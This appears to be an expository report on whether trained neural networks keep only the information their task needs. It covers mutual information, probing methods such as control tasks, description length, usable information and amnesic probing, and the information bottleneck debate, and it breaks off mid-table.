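# Do trained neural networks store only what their task needs?

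## What it means to store only what a task needs

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The results for one input, called the layer's activations, form a vector, which is the layer's *representation* of that input. Training adjusts the weights to lower a *training objective*, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The usual objective for a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, is cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer $y$.

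Cross-entropy loss depends only on a network's output. A network trained to tell cats from dogs is therefore not penalised if its middle layers still encode the colour of the sofa in the photo. Some researchers have nevertheless proposed that training pushes representations to keep little more than the answer requires. This report calls that hypothesis *information minimisation*.

Researchers who study the internals of networks often assume, without arguing for it, something close to the claim that networks store only what their task needs. *What Should/Do/Can LSTMs Learn When Parsing Auxiliary Verb Constructions?* (2019), a study of networks that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, is more open about this assumption than most. It tests whether the network's vectors for verbs contain information about agreement and transitivity (whether the verb takes an object), which the network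 was not trained to report. It then treats it as reasonable to assume that if the parser has learned this information, the information is useful for parsing. That assumption is safe only if networks do not learn and keep information that is useless for their task.

### Counting information in bits

Information theory supplies the units. The *entropy* of a random quantity $X$ measures how uncertain its value is:

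$$H(X) = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(X)].$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is rarely a surprise. The *mutual information* between an input $X$ and a representation $T$ is the number of bits that knowing $T$ removes, on average, from the uncertainty about $X$:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T).$$

Here $H(X \mid T)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $T$. If $T$ determines $X$, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information equals the entropy of $X$. If $T$ and $X$ are independent, the mutual information is zero.

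These two quantities give "only what a task needs" an exact meaning. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) uses definitions that much of the later work shares. Write $Y$ for the task's correct answer. A representation is *sufficient* if $I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)$, meaning it keeps everything the input reveals about the answer. It cannot hold more than that, because processing an input cannot create new information about the answer. A representation is *minimal* if it has the smallest $I(X;T)$ among all sufficient representations. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) explains more plainly that the target fully determines a minimal representation, so nothing else about the input affects the representation once the target is fixed.

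The ordinary cross-entropy loss has no term for $I(X;T)$, the information that the representation $T$ carries about the input $X$. Achille and Soatto describe the information bottleneck objective as the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty on this information. Most networks train without that penalty, so if their representations end up minimal, something other than the stated objective is the cause.

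### A task with three bits

Suppose the input is three independent fair bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the label is $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they match. The label does not depend on $c$. The input has 3 bits of entropy and the label has 1. Four possible representations compare as follows.

| Representation | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
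|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a, b, c)$ | 3 | 1 | yes | no |
| $(a, b)$ | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| $a$ XOR $b$ | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | no | no |

The pair $(a,b)$ leaves out the useless bit but is still not minimal. It contains a surplus bit that distinguishes the input (0,1) from the input (1,0), although both have the label 1.

Knowing $a$ alone doesn't help predict the label, since both labels are equally likely whether $a$ is 0 or 1, but knowing $a$ and $b$ together determines it. Achille and Soatto define a *nuisance* as anything that affects the input but has zero mutual information with the label. Both $a$ and $c$ fit this definition, yet no network can solve the task without using $a$. A stricter definition is needed to distinguish $c$ from $a$. A variable is *task-irrelevant* in the full sense if it never helps predict the label, whatever else one already knows, and $c$ meets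 this condition.

A real experiment in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) raises this problem. In the task, borrowed from neuroscience, a network receives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and has to choose the target, left or right, that matches the dominant colour. The red target's side changes at random from trial to trial, so the dominant colour alone does not predict left or right, just as $a$ alone does not predict $a$ XOR $b$. The network needs the colour to work out the direction but not afterwards, so whether the colour is surplus depends on which layer one examines.

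The surplus and the nuisances turn out to be the same thing counted twice. For a sufficient representation, Achille and Soatto prove that the information about any nuisance $N$ obeys

$$I(T;N) \le I(X;T) - I(X;Y),$$

and that when the input fixes the label, as it does here, some nuisance reaches the limit. The full copy $(a,b,c)$ has a surplus of $3 - 1 = 2$ bits, and the pair $(a,c)$, which is jointly unrelated to the label, accounts for both. For $(a,b)$ the surplus is 1 bit, and $a$ alone accounts for it. For $a$ XOR $b$ it is zero, so no nuisance survives. This is why the theory can move from "stores little" to "ignores irrelevant variation": for sufficient representations, shrinking the total has to squeeze out nuisances, since there is nothing else left to give up.

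Minimality may also be impossible for a particular layer. A single ReLU unit, which computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, cannot compute XOR. A textbook solution uses two units, which respond to $a + b$ and to $a + b - 1$, and the output layer combines them. Together the two units record whether the sum is 0, 1 or 2, which takes 1.5 bits. Although this network solves the task perfectly and stores nothing about $c$, its hidden layer still holds half a bit more than the minimum. More units would not help, because a layer that held only the XOR would need at least one unit that computes it by itself.

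### Laziness and targetedness

The phrase "store only what a task needs" covers two properties. *Laziness* is storing no more information than necessary, with as few resources as possible. *Targetedness* is keeping the information that the training objective needs and filtering out the rest. (Laziness in this sense is unrelated to the "lazy regime" of training, which *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) describes as one where hidden representations hardly change from where they started.) The one-bit representation $a$ XOR $b$ is both lazy and targeted, and if every network stored information this way, we wouldn't need separate terms.

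Storing $c$ takes exactly as many bits as storing $a$ XOR $b$, but $c$ is useless for the task. $I(X;T)$ is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

A network that kept only $c$ would be guessing, so no network that works will do this. But the same gap can occur between representations that solve the task. For example, $(a,b)$ and $(a \text{ XOR } b,\ c)$ both hold 2 bits and are both sufficient. The surplus in $(a,b)$ comes from inputs the network needed to compute the answer, whereas the surplus in the second pair is $c$, which was never useful. A search for $c$ would find it only in the second pair, but a measurement of total information would give the same result for both. Evidence that a network compresses its input is therefore not enough to show that it compresses selectively, and finding one irrelevant property in a representation is only weak evidence of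 how economical the whole is.

Targetedness can also be judged by a coarser or a stricter standard. $(a,b)$ is perfectly targeted by the coarser one, since it contains exactly the input bits the computation uses, but it still keeps a distinction that no longer matters for the label, so it fails the stricter one. Most experiments test the coarser standard, because a researcher can pick a property like $c$, vary it independently of the label and look for it in the activations.

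The number of units a network uses also matters, not just the number of bits it stores. A network might store $a$ XOR $b$ in a hundred units at once. The mutual information would still be 1 bit, but the network would be using a hundred times as many units as it needs. Achille and Soatto make the same distinction when they point out that a minimal representation need not have small dimension.

### Why accuracy cannot decide the matter

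A network's performance doesn't show whether it stores only what its task needs. A network that does well must have found the relevant information, but it may have kept irrelevant information too. Suppose two networks both solve the three-bit task. One computes $a$ XOR $b$ early and passes on only the result. The other copies $a$, $b$ and $c$ unchanged from layer to layer and computes the XOR just before the end. They give the same output on all eight inputs, so their accuracy and loss are the same on any test set.

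Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, used this to criticize a published experiment. Orhan and Ma had trained a network to estimate a hidden quantity from two noisy cues, frozen it, and attached its hidden layer to a larger network that received a third cue. The combined network made optimal estimates, which seemed to show that the frozen part represented a posterior, a full probability distribution over the hidden quantity given the cues. Kalburge and Lengyel observed that a "copycat" network, which merely passes its two cues through, would support the larger network equally well, because the raw input is always a sufficient representation of itself and a capable enough later stage can compute the estimates from it. They call the mistake of inferring a posterior from such results the readout fallacy.

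They then compared trained networks with an actual copycat. The cues came from two populations of 50 simulated neurons, and the networks had one hidden layer of 200 units. After training, separate decoding networks tried to reconstruct the original input from the hidden layer. In general, the decoders did about as well with the trained networks as with the copycat, so the trained networks had rearranged their input into a more convenient form without compressing it. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence of 40 measurements one at a time and had only 13 hidden units, lost some of the older measurements, but much less thoroughly than the mathematically optimal method would. Cutting them to 5 hidden units still did not produce the minimal code.

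This is good evidence that a network can do a task well without filtering, but weaker evidence about networks in general. The feedforward networks had 200 hidden units for 100 inputs, so copying was easy, and nothing in their training penalized it. The standard for minimality is also debatable. Kalburge and Lengyel count a code as minimal when it holds the whole posterior and nothing more, but they trained the networks on mean squared error, for which the best answer is just the posterior's average. In one condition, where the networks later had to cope with signal strengths outside their training range, the hidden layer gradually shed information during training and ended up behaving like a model that tracks the average and treats the uncertainty as fixed. Kalburge and Lengyel regard this as an error, but it looks more like targetedness if the standard is what the objective needed. The choice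 of standard makes little difference to the other feedforward results, because a layer that lets one rebuild the input about as well as a copy would isn't minimal by either standard.

### Present, easy to read, used

Kalburge and Lengyel also distinguish two possible meanings of "compression". A network may destroy irrelevant information, so that no later stage can recover it. Or it may keep the information in a direction of the activation space to which the readout gives zero weight, so that $c$ is still in the representation but doesn't affect the output. Much confusion about what networks store comes from conflating three claims: that a property is present in a representation, that it is easy to read out, and that the network uses it.

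Presence is measured by mutual information, and it is easy to achieve. Both $(a,b,c)$ and $a$ XOR $b$ carry exactly 1 bit of information about the label. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) makes the same point about language models, whose vectors for each word depend on the whole sentence. Following earlier work, it treats the mutual information between these vectors and the sentence's grammatical structure as constant, equal to what the sentence itself carries. On that view, every layer of every such model "contains" the syntax, as does the plain text.

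How much information can be read from a representation depends on the decoder. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy to report the XOR of two bits $a$ and $b$ can do no better than assign probability one half every time, so it extracts zero bits. A classifier with a small hidden layer extracts the full bit from the same input. Kleinman and colleagues call the amount extracted usable information, and define it as the entropy of a property minus the cross-entropy that a decoder of a chosen kind achieves on fresh data. Unlike mutual information, it can rise from one layer to the next, because a layer can put information into a form that the decoder can use. Some researchers think this is the measure that matters. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, a blog post about classifiers trained on frozen representations (*probes*), argues that a system knows exactly what it makes easier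 to predict.

The middle layers of the copying network hold $c$ in a form that the simplest classifier can read, but $c$ has no effect on anything the network does. Finding information in a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can get the property wrong. A probe that reads frozen activations tests only the first condition. Testing the second requires intervening on the network. For example, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, deleted the units that a probe singled out and checked whether performance dropped.

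*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared how well probes could recover syntactic structure from language models with how well the same models handled specific points of grammar. Probe scores didn't predict performance even on subject-verb agreement, where one would expect models to rely on syntax. The scores of a control probe, trained on something other than grammar, correlated strongly with how well the models handled irregular word forms. A correlation across models tests use less directly than deleting units does, and it can't show that the models ignore syntax. But these results make it hard to treat a good probe score as a sign that the network needed the information, an inference the 2019 parsing study relied on.

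## How retained information is measured

Most evidence about what a network's representations contain comes from probes. The usual test case is part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word of a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model that reads a sentence in both directions and gives each word a vector that depends on its context. A probing experiment of this kind has four steps.

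1. Freeze the network, so that training the probe cannot change the representations.
2. Collect representations. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo on 39,832 sentences in which annotators had given every word one of 45 tags, and recorded the vector for each word.
3. Train the probe to predict the tag $z$ from the vector $t$. A linear probe computes $q(z \mid t) = \mathrm{softmax}(At + b)$, where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities and training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. The probe receives one vector at a time and never sees the rest of the sentence.
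4. Test the probe on new sentences and compare its accuracy with baselines.

Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on ELMo's first layer predicted 97.2% of part-of-speech tags correctly. They also passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a network with random weights, and a linear probe on that untrained network's output scored 96.3%. The first score alone is therefore not strong evidence that ELMo has learned about parts of speech. Most words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can get most tags right by recognising the word.

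### When the probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because they are arbitrary. A probe can predict them only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising the tag that goes with it. The *selectivity* of a probe is

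$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The table gives their results in percent for a linear probe and for a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Representation | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
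| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

ELMo's first layer is slightly more accurate than its second on parts of speech (97.2 against 96.6 with the linear probe), but its selectivity is clearly lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get some of their accuracy from recognising the word, which is easier there. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by less than a point on the real tags and by roughly 20 points on the random ones, so the larger probe mostly gains capacity to memorise. For ELMo's first layer, shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units cut accuracy on the random tags from 92.8% to 80.6% and lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point. Dropout,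 which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes but did not reliably improve selectivity.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to using selectivity as a guide because it favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also point out that the best possible solution to a control task would be a lookup table, so the task imitates language poorly.

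The test sets are part of the problem. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data. In one dataset for chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases, looking up the training label would give the right answer for about 90% of the test items. When they removed the repeated items from the test sets, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% on the language model BERT and by 25% on a copy with random weights. The drop was larger for the random network in 11 of the 17 datasets, and four of the other six had little to memorise. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that an ordinary probe can distinguish trained from untrained networks if the test items require more than recall.

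### Charging the probe for its effort

Accuracy does not measure how much effort a probe needs to extract the information. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring that effort in bits. Suppose Alice has representations $t_i$ and their labels $z_i$, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in the shortest possible message. If both already had a trained probe $p$, the message would take $-\sum_i \log_2 p(z_i \mid t_i)$ bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy loss. But Bob does not have the probe, so a fair count must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

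Voita and Titov's *online code* includes this cost indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at items $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_S$, the total is

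$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(z_{n_i+1:n_{i+1}} \mid t_{n_i+1:n_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $n_i$ labels. A probe that catches on after a few examples compresses nearly everything, so the code is short. Their alternative, the *variational code*, charges for the probe's weights directly and prunes units that are not worth their cost.

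For ELMo's context-free word vectors, the online code ranks real and random tags more sensibly than probe accuracy does. A probe scored 96.3% on random tags and 93.7% on real ones, which would suggest that the vectors encode random tags better than grammar. The online code took about 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. The pruned probes were also smaller for the real tags, with hidden layers of 33 and 49 units, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags.

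Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% on the first layer of trained ELMo and 95.7% on a version with random weights, while the online code was 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one. Voita and Titov report that their variational and online codes agree, which is mostly true, but the two disagree on coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing). For the second layer, the variational code is slightly shorter for the random network, whereas the online code is clearly shorter for the trained one.

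A single score for quality and effort also depends on how the two are weighted, which the score doesn't show. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, note that the variational approach depends on a prior, an assumption about which probe weights are likely, and that a researcher can choose a prior to favour certain probes. They prefer to plot accuracy against complexity for many probes and keep those that no other probe beats on both. They measure complexity by the size of the probe's weight matrix or by how well the probe memorises shuffled labels. Judging by simplicity alone would favour a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position assigned to the word, zeros everywhere else and no information about context, while judging by accuracy alone would reduce probing to building the best tagger. They also found that easy properties such as parts of speech barely distinguish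 BERT from context-free vectors, but that reconstructing a sentence's full dependency tree shows a wide gap between them.

### Why mutual information cannot separate layers

Mutual information avoids the question of complexity, since it does not depend on any particular probe. Write $Z$ for the property and $H_q(Z \mid T)$ for the cross-entropy of a probe $q$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues start from the bound

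$$I(T;Z) \ge H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid T).$$

A probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound on the information in a representation. Estimating that information therefore calls for the best probe available, however large, and the worry that the probe has "just learned the task" does not apply.

The trouble is that the exact answer is known in advance. Suppose no two inputs produce the same representation. Then some function $f^{-1}$ recovers the input from the representation, and since processing cannot create information,

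$$I(X;Z) \ge I(T;Z) \ge I(f^{-1}(T);Z) = I(X;Z).$$

If each layer of a language model maps different sentences to different vectors, then every layer has the same mutual information with any property $Z$ of the sentence as the sentence itself does. In this sense, every layer "contains" the sentence's syntax. The assumption is mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share exactly the same vector.

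This argument is a problem for information minimisation, because an invertible layer keeps all the information about its input and so can never be minimal for a task that needs less, however it is trained. Estimates that sort activations into bins avoid this conclusion only by introducing errors of their own. The argument does not cover every network, though. The two-unit network for XOR described earlier gives the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) identical activations, so it loses the distinction between them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Where the argument holds, it gives more reason to doubt the measure than to conclude that the network retains information in any useful sense, because two vectors that differ only in the tenth decimal place count as fully distinguishable even if no later layer can separate them.

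Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because each one determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. Yet the estimates were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data, and call for a formal account of how easy information is to extract.

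### Usable information and the choice of reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such an account in a general theory of usable information. Their motivating example is an intercepted message in code. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but it is useless to someone who cannot break it. They therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use and define

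$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid T), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid T) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[t](z)\right].$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid T)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that predictors in the family can approach when given the representation. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the same quantity for predictors given no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a restricted family, decoding the message raises usable information, and an invertible layer that scrambles readable information lowers it. An invertible network can therefore meaningfully be said to discard information.

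Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of usable information shrinks as the sample grows, provided the family of predictors is not too complex.

Every answer depends on $\mathcal{V}$, so a researcher needs a reason to prefer one family to another. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* proposes using a family of probes with the same form as the network component that would have to use the information. For a final layer that computes a softmax of weighted sums, that means a linear probe. For the middle of a transformer, the design behind BERT and most later language models, the paper uses an attention head, which is the only kind of component that combines information from several words.

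An attention head scores each pair of words by $(K t_i)^\top (Q t_j)$, where $K$ and $Q$ are learned matrices, and converts the scores into weights. The probe works the same way, but its matrices start from random values and are trained to put the weight on pairs of words that are linked in the sentence's dependency tree. English sentences contain an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 of those bits from BERT, and up to 27.7 and 25.5 from two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa. It could not do the same with an untrained transformer. A more restricted probe with $K = Q$, modelled on earlier work, recovered only 23 bits, so the earlier choice of probe had understated the models' knowledge of syntax.

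This tells us what an attention head could extract. BERT's individual heads did not compute weights that closely resembled syntax trees, although several heads might do so together. The principle also applies to only one component at a time. A property that the next component cannot extract may become extractable two layers later, just as the XOR of two bits does after a hidden layer processes them. If a probe shaped like a component fails, that component cannot extract the property, but the network may still retain it.

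### Success without linguistic structure

A probe may succeed by reading something other than the property it was trained to predict. The standard argument for probing one vector at a time is that the probe cannot combine information from several words, so any knowledge of sentence structure must already be in the vector. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested this by training probes to name a word's neighbours from the word's own vector. The probes chose among 8,282 words and, using BERT's vectors, identified the next word up to 62.3% of the time and the previous word up to 51.2%. For words three positions away, the best accuracy was 14.7%, compared with about 6% from BERT's context-free input vectors.

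A BERT vector holds a rough copy of the surrounding text, and a probe could infer the grammar from that copy. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the *context-only hypothesis*, in which the probe relies only on the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that the usual baselines cannot rule it out. Random tags test only memorisation, and context-free vectors contain no information about the neighbours. An untrained network does mix in context, but it may preserve the neighbours less well than a trained one.

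Restricting the probe did not resolve the question either. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that, with up to 1,024 training examples, probes for the type of grammatical relation between two words did better on BERT's context-free input layer than on its sixth layer. If BERT encoded these relations explicitly, one would expect the sixth layer's advantage to be greatest when the probe has few examples to learn from. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the probes first learn simple cues, such as the word "the", which are easier to detect in the input layer.

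The context-only hypothesis is less of a problem for research on retention than for research on grammar, because a network whose vectors contain the neighbouring words has still kept information about its input. But it does affect which properties to test. A probe may recover a supposedly useless property from traces of other information that the task needs, which would make the network look less selective than it is.

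### Removing a property to test whether it is used

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a network uses a property that a probe finds in its representations. They delete the property and measure how the network's output changes. To delete it, they train a linear probe to predict the property, then project the representations onto the directions that the probe does not use. They train another probe on what remains and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then pass the resulting vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

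Deleting any directions may harm BERT's predictions, so a control run deletes the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly with the words visible in the input. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed |
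|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Parts of speech matter a great deal for predicting words, since removing information about them does far more harm than removing random directions. A probe can easily read phrase boundaries, but removing them does no harm, so BERT still stores them at this point in the network even though it can predict words without them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (0.09), but with so few data points, anything short of a very strong correlation would have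 been hard to detect.

The result for dependency relations is weaker than it looks, because removing random directions did nearly as much damage. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which left little to predict words from. Elazar and colleagues also gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its last step. This restored most of the lost performance for the other properties, but for dependency relations it reached only 73.8%. The results were different when they repeated the test on hidden words, which BERT is trained to predict. Removing dependency relations and removing random directions both left accuracy at 4.7%. Removing phrase ends now lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random directions.

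The procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect, so information about the property may remain in nonlinear form. This is a bigger problem when several layers follow than when the next step is linear.

### What a fair test of discarding needs

Most of these disputes concern claims that a network *has* learned something, where the risk is that the probe is too powerful. When the claim is that a network has *discarded* something, the probe can fail because it is too weak, because it had too few examples, or because the property was never readable in the first place. Four safeguards address these possibilities.

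An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much information survives without any learning. Layers with random weights already obscure some of their input, so a low score on the trained network is evidence about training only if the untrained network scores higher. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are a small example, because accuracy on them depends on how easily a probe can recognise the word. With a linear probe, accuracy was 75.7% on the untrained network and 65.2% on ELMo's second layer, so training seems to have made the word harder to recognise. Adding a hidden layer to the probe narrowed the gap from 10.5 points to 7.3, which suggests that some of the apparent loss was only a change in how the information was encoded.

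Probing the input layer shows whether the property was present to begin with. Comparing layers directly is risky when they differ in size, because a probe on longer vectors has more weights to train. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that joining ELMo's word vectors to copies of themselves, which adds no information, made probes learn faster from small samples. The conditional form of usable information suits this comparison because it measures how much one source improves a probe's predictions when the probe already has another source. Researchers can use it to measure how much the input adds to what a probe can predict from the layer.

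To test whether a network lost a property because its task didn't require it, researchers can compare it with a matched network, which has the same architecture and kind of input but a task that does require the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) made this comparison for tense and for the grammatical number of subjects and objects. The word vectors were trained from scratch, so that no earlier training could supply the property, and probe scores were similar whether or not the task required it. Someone who probed only the networks whose task required tense would have wrongly concluded that they encoded it because of the task. A difference in scores would have suggested that the task was the cause, provided the property was not correlated with something else that one of the tasks required. Such correlations are easier to control in artificial data. The same paper includes a synthetic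 task in which the property is whether a sentence contains the character "c", and the researchers could set how closely that property was correlated with the answer.

Finally, a probe's failure is informative only if the probe is strong enough to find the property when it is present. The matched network also helps test this. If a probe easily reads the property from the network that needs it but fails on the other, the probe is not too weak to read the property in general. It might still be too weak for the way the second network encodes it, so the researcher should try larger probes and more training data until the score stops rising. Even then, a probe's cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on the information present. A score at chance level shows that probes of that size, trained on that much data, cannot recover the property, but a better probe might.

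## Does training itself remove information?

Suppose a probe reads some property less accurately from a trained network than from an untrained one. Cross-entropy loss does not explain the difference. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and some store far less about the input than others, so how much a network stores depends on which setting training reaches. Researchers have proposed several influences on which setting that is, including the randomness of training, the shape of the activation function, penalties on the weights and their initial size.

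### The information bottleneck objective

The *information bottleneck* is an objective that charges for storage explicitly. Given an input $X$ and an answer $Y$, it looks for the representation $T$ that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term adds 1 to the score for every bit that $T$ holds about the input, and the second subtracts $\beta$ for every bit that $T$ holds about the label. In the three-bit task, where the label is $a$ XOR $b$, setting $\beta = 5$ gives the full copy $(a,b,c)$ a score of $3 - 5 = -2$, the pair $(a,b)$ a score of $-3$, and $a$ XOR $b$ a score of $-4$, the lowest possible. If $\beta$ is below 1, storing a bit about the label adds more to the score than it subtracts, so it is best to store nothing.

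*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) relates this objective to ordinary training. Lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on $I(T;Y)$, but cross-entropy includes no penalty on $I(X;T)$. Without that penalty, all three representations of the three-bit task score the same. Researchers can add the penalty to the loss, as the variational information bottleneck does. The disputed claim is that ordinary training compresses the representation without it.

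### The two-phase experiment

The claim comes from Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Their inputs were patterns of 12 binary values, one for each of 12 points on a sphere. All $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ patterns were equally likely, so the input had 12 bits of entropy. The label came from a yes-or-no rule that gives the same result when the sphere is rotated. Patterns that can be rotated into each other form a group, and the label depends only on which of the 64 groups a pattern belongs to. Recording just the group would take at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, so a network could drop at least half of the information in its input without losing any information about the label. The researchers also made the rule slightly random, so the input contained about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

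The network's layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. All but the final layer used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time using small random batches of examples. To measure information, they divided the range of each unit's output into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. They repeated the training from 50 random starts and tracked $I(X;T)$ and $I(T;Y)$ for every layer.

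In Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiments, the network's layers gained information about the label over the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). Over the remaining thousands of epochs, the layers' measured information about the input fell. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby call these periods the fitting and compression phases, and suggest that compression is largely responsible for deep networks' ability to handle new examples. However, when they trained on only 5% of the patterns instead of 85%, the layers also lost information about the label during the compression phase.

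Their explanation relies on the noise in the gradients, the estimates of how each weight should change:

1. Early in training, different batches mostly agree on the direction in which the weights should move, and the error falls quickly.
2. After about 350 epochs the error is small, and the differences between batches outweigh what they have in common. The weights then wander almost at random among settings that keep the training error low.
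3. Such wandering tends towards the most spread-out distribution of weights that the error allows.
4. This in turn, they argue, maximises $H(X \mid T)$. Since $H(X)$ is fixed, the layer's information about the input falls to a minimum.

The same account gives a reason to use many layers. If the time needed to remove information by random wandering grows exponentially with the amount, removing six units in one layer takes a time proportional to $e^6 \approx 403$, while six layers that remove one unit each take only $6e \approx 16$. In the experiments, a network with one hidden layer had not learned the rule well after 10,000 epochs, while the output layer of a network with six hidden layers had all the relevant information within 400. This result fits the theory, but deeper networks could learn faster for other reasons.

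### What the bins measure

Tanh is strictly increasing, so it never maps two different numbers to the same output. For almost any setting of the weights, the 4,096 inputs produce 4,096 different vectors in every layer. As with the invertible encoder, the true mutual information is therefore $\log_2 4096 = 12$ bits in every layer, both before and after training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, and the curves converged to a constant 12 bits. The fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured therefore cannot have been a fall in mutual information.

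Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, show where the fall comes from. They consider a single tanh unit that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight $w$, and they sort its output into 30 bins. The outermost bins begin at about ±0.933, so any weighted input beyond ±1.68 lands in one of them. The measured information can be calculated directly:

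| Weight $w$ | Share of inputs in the two end bins | Measured information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
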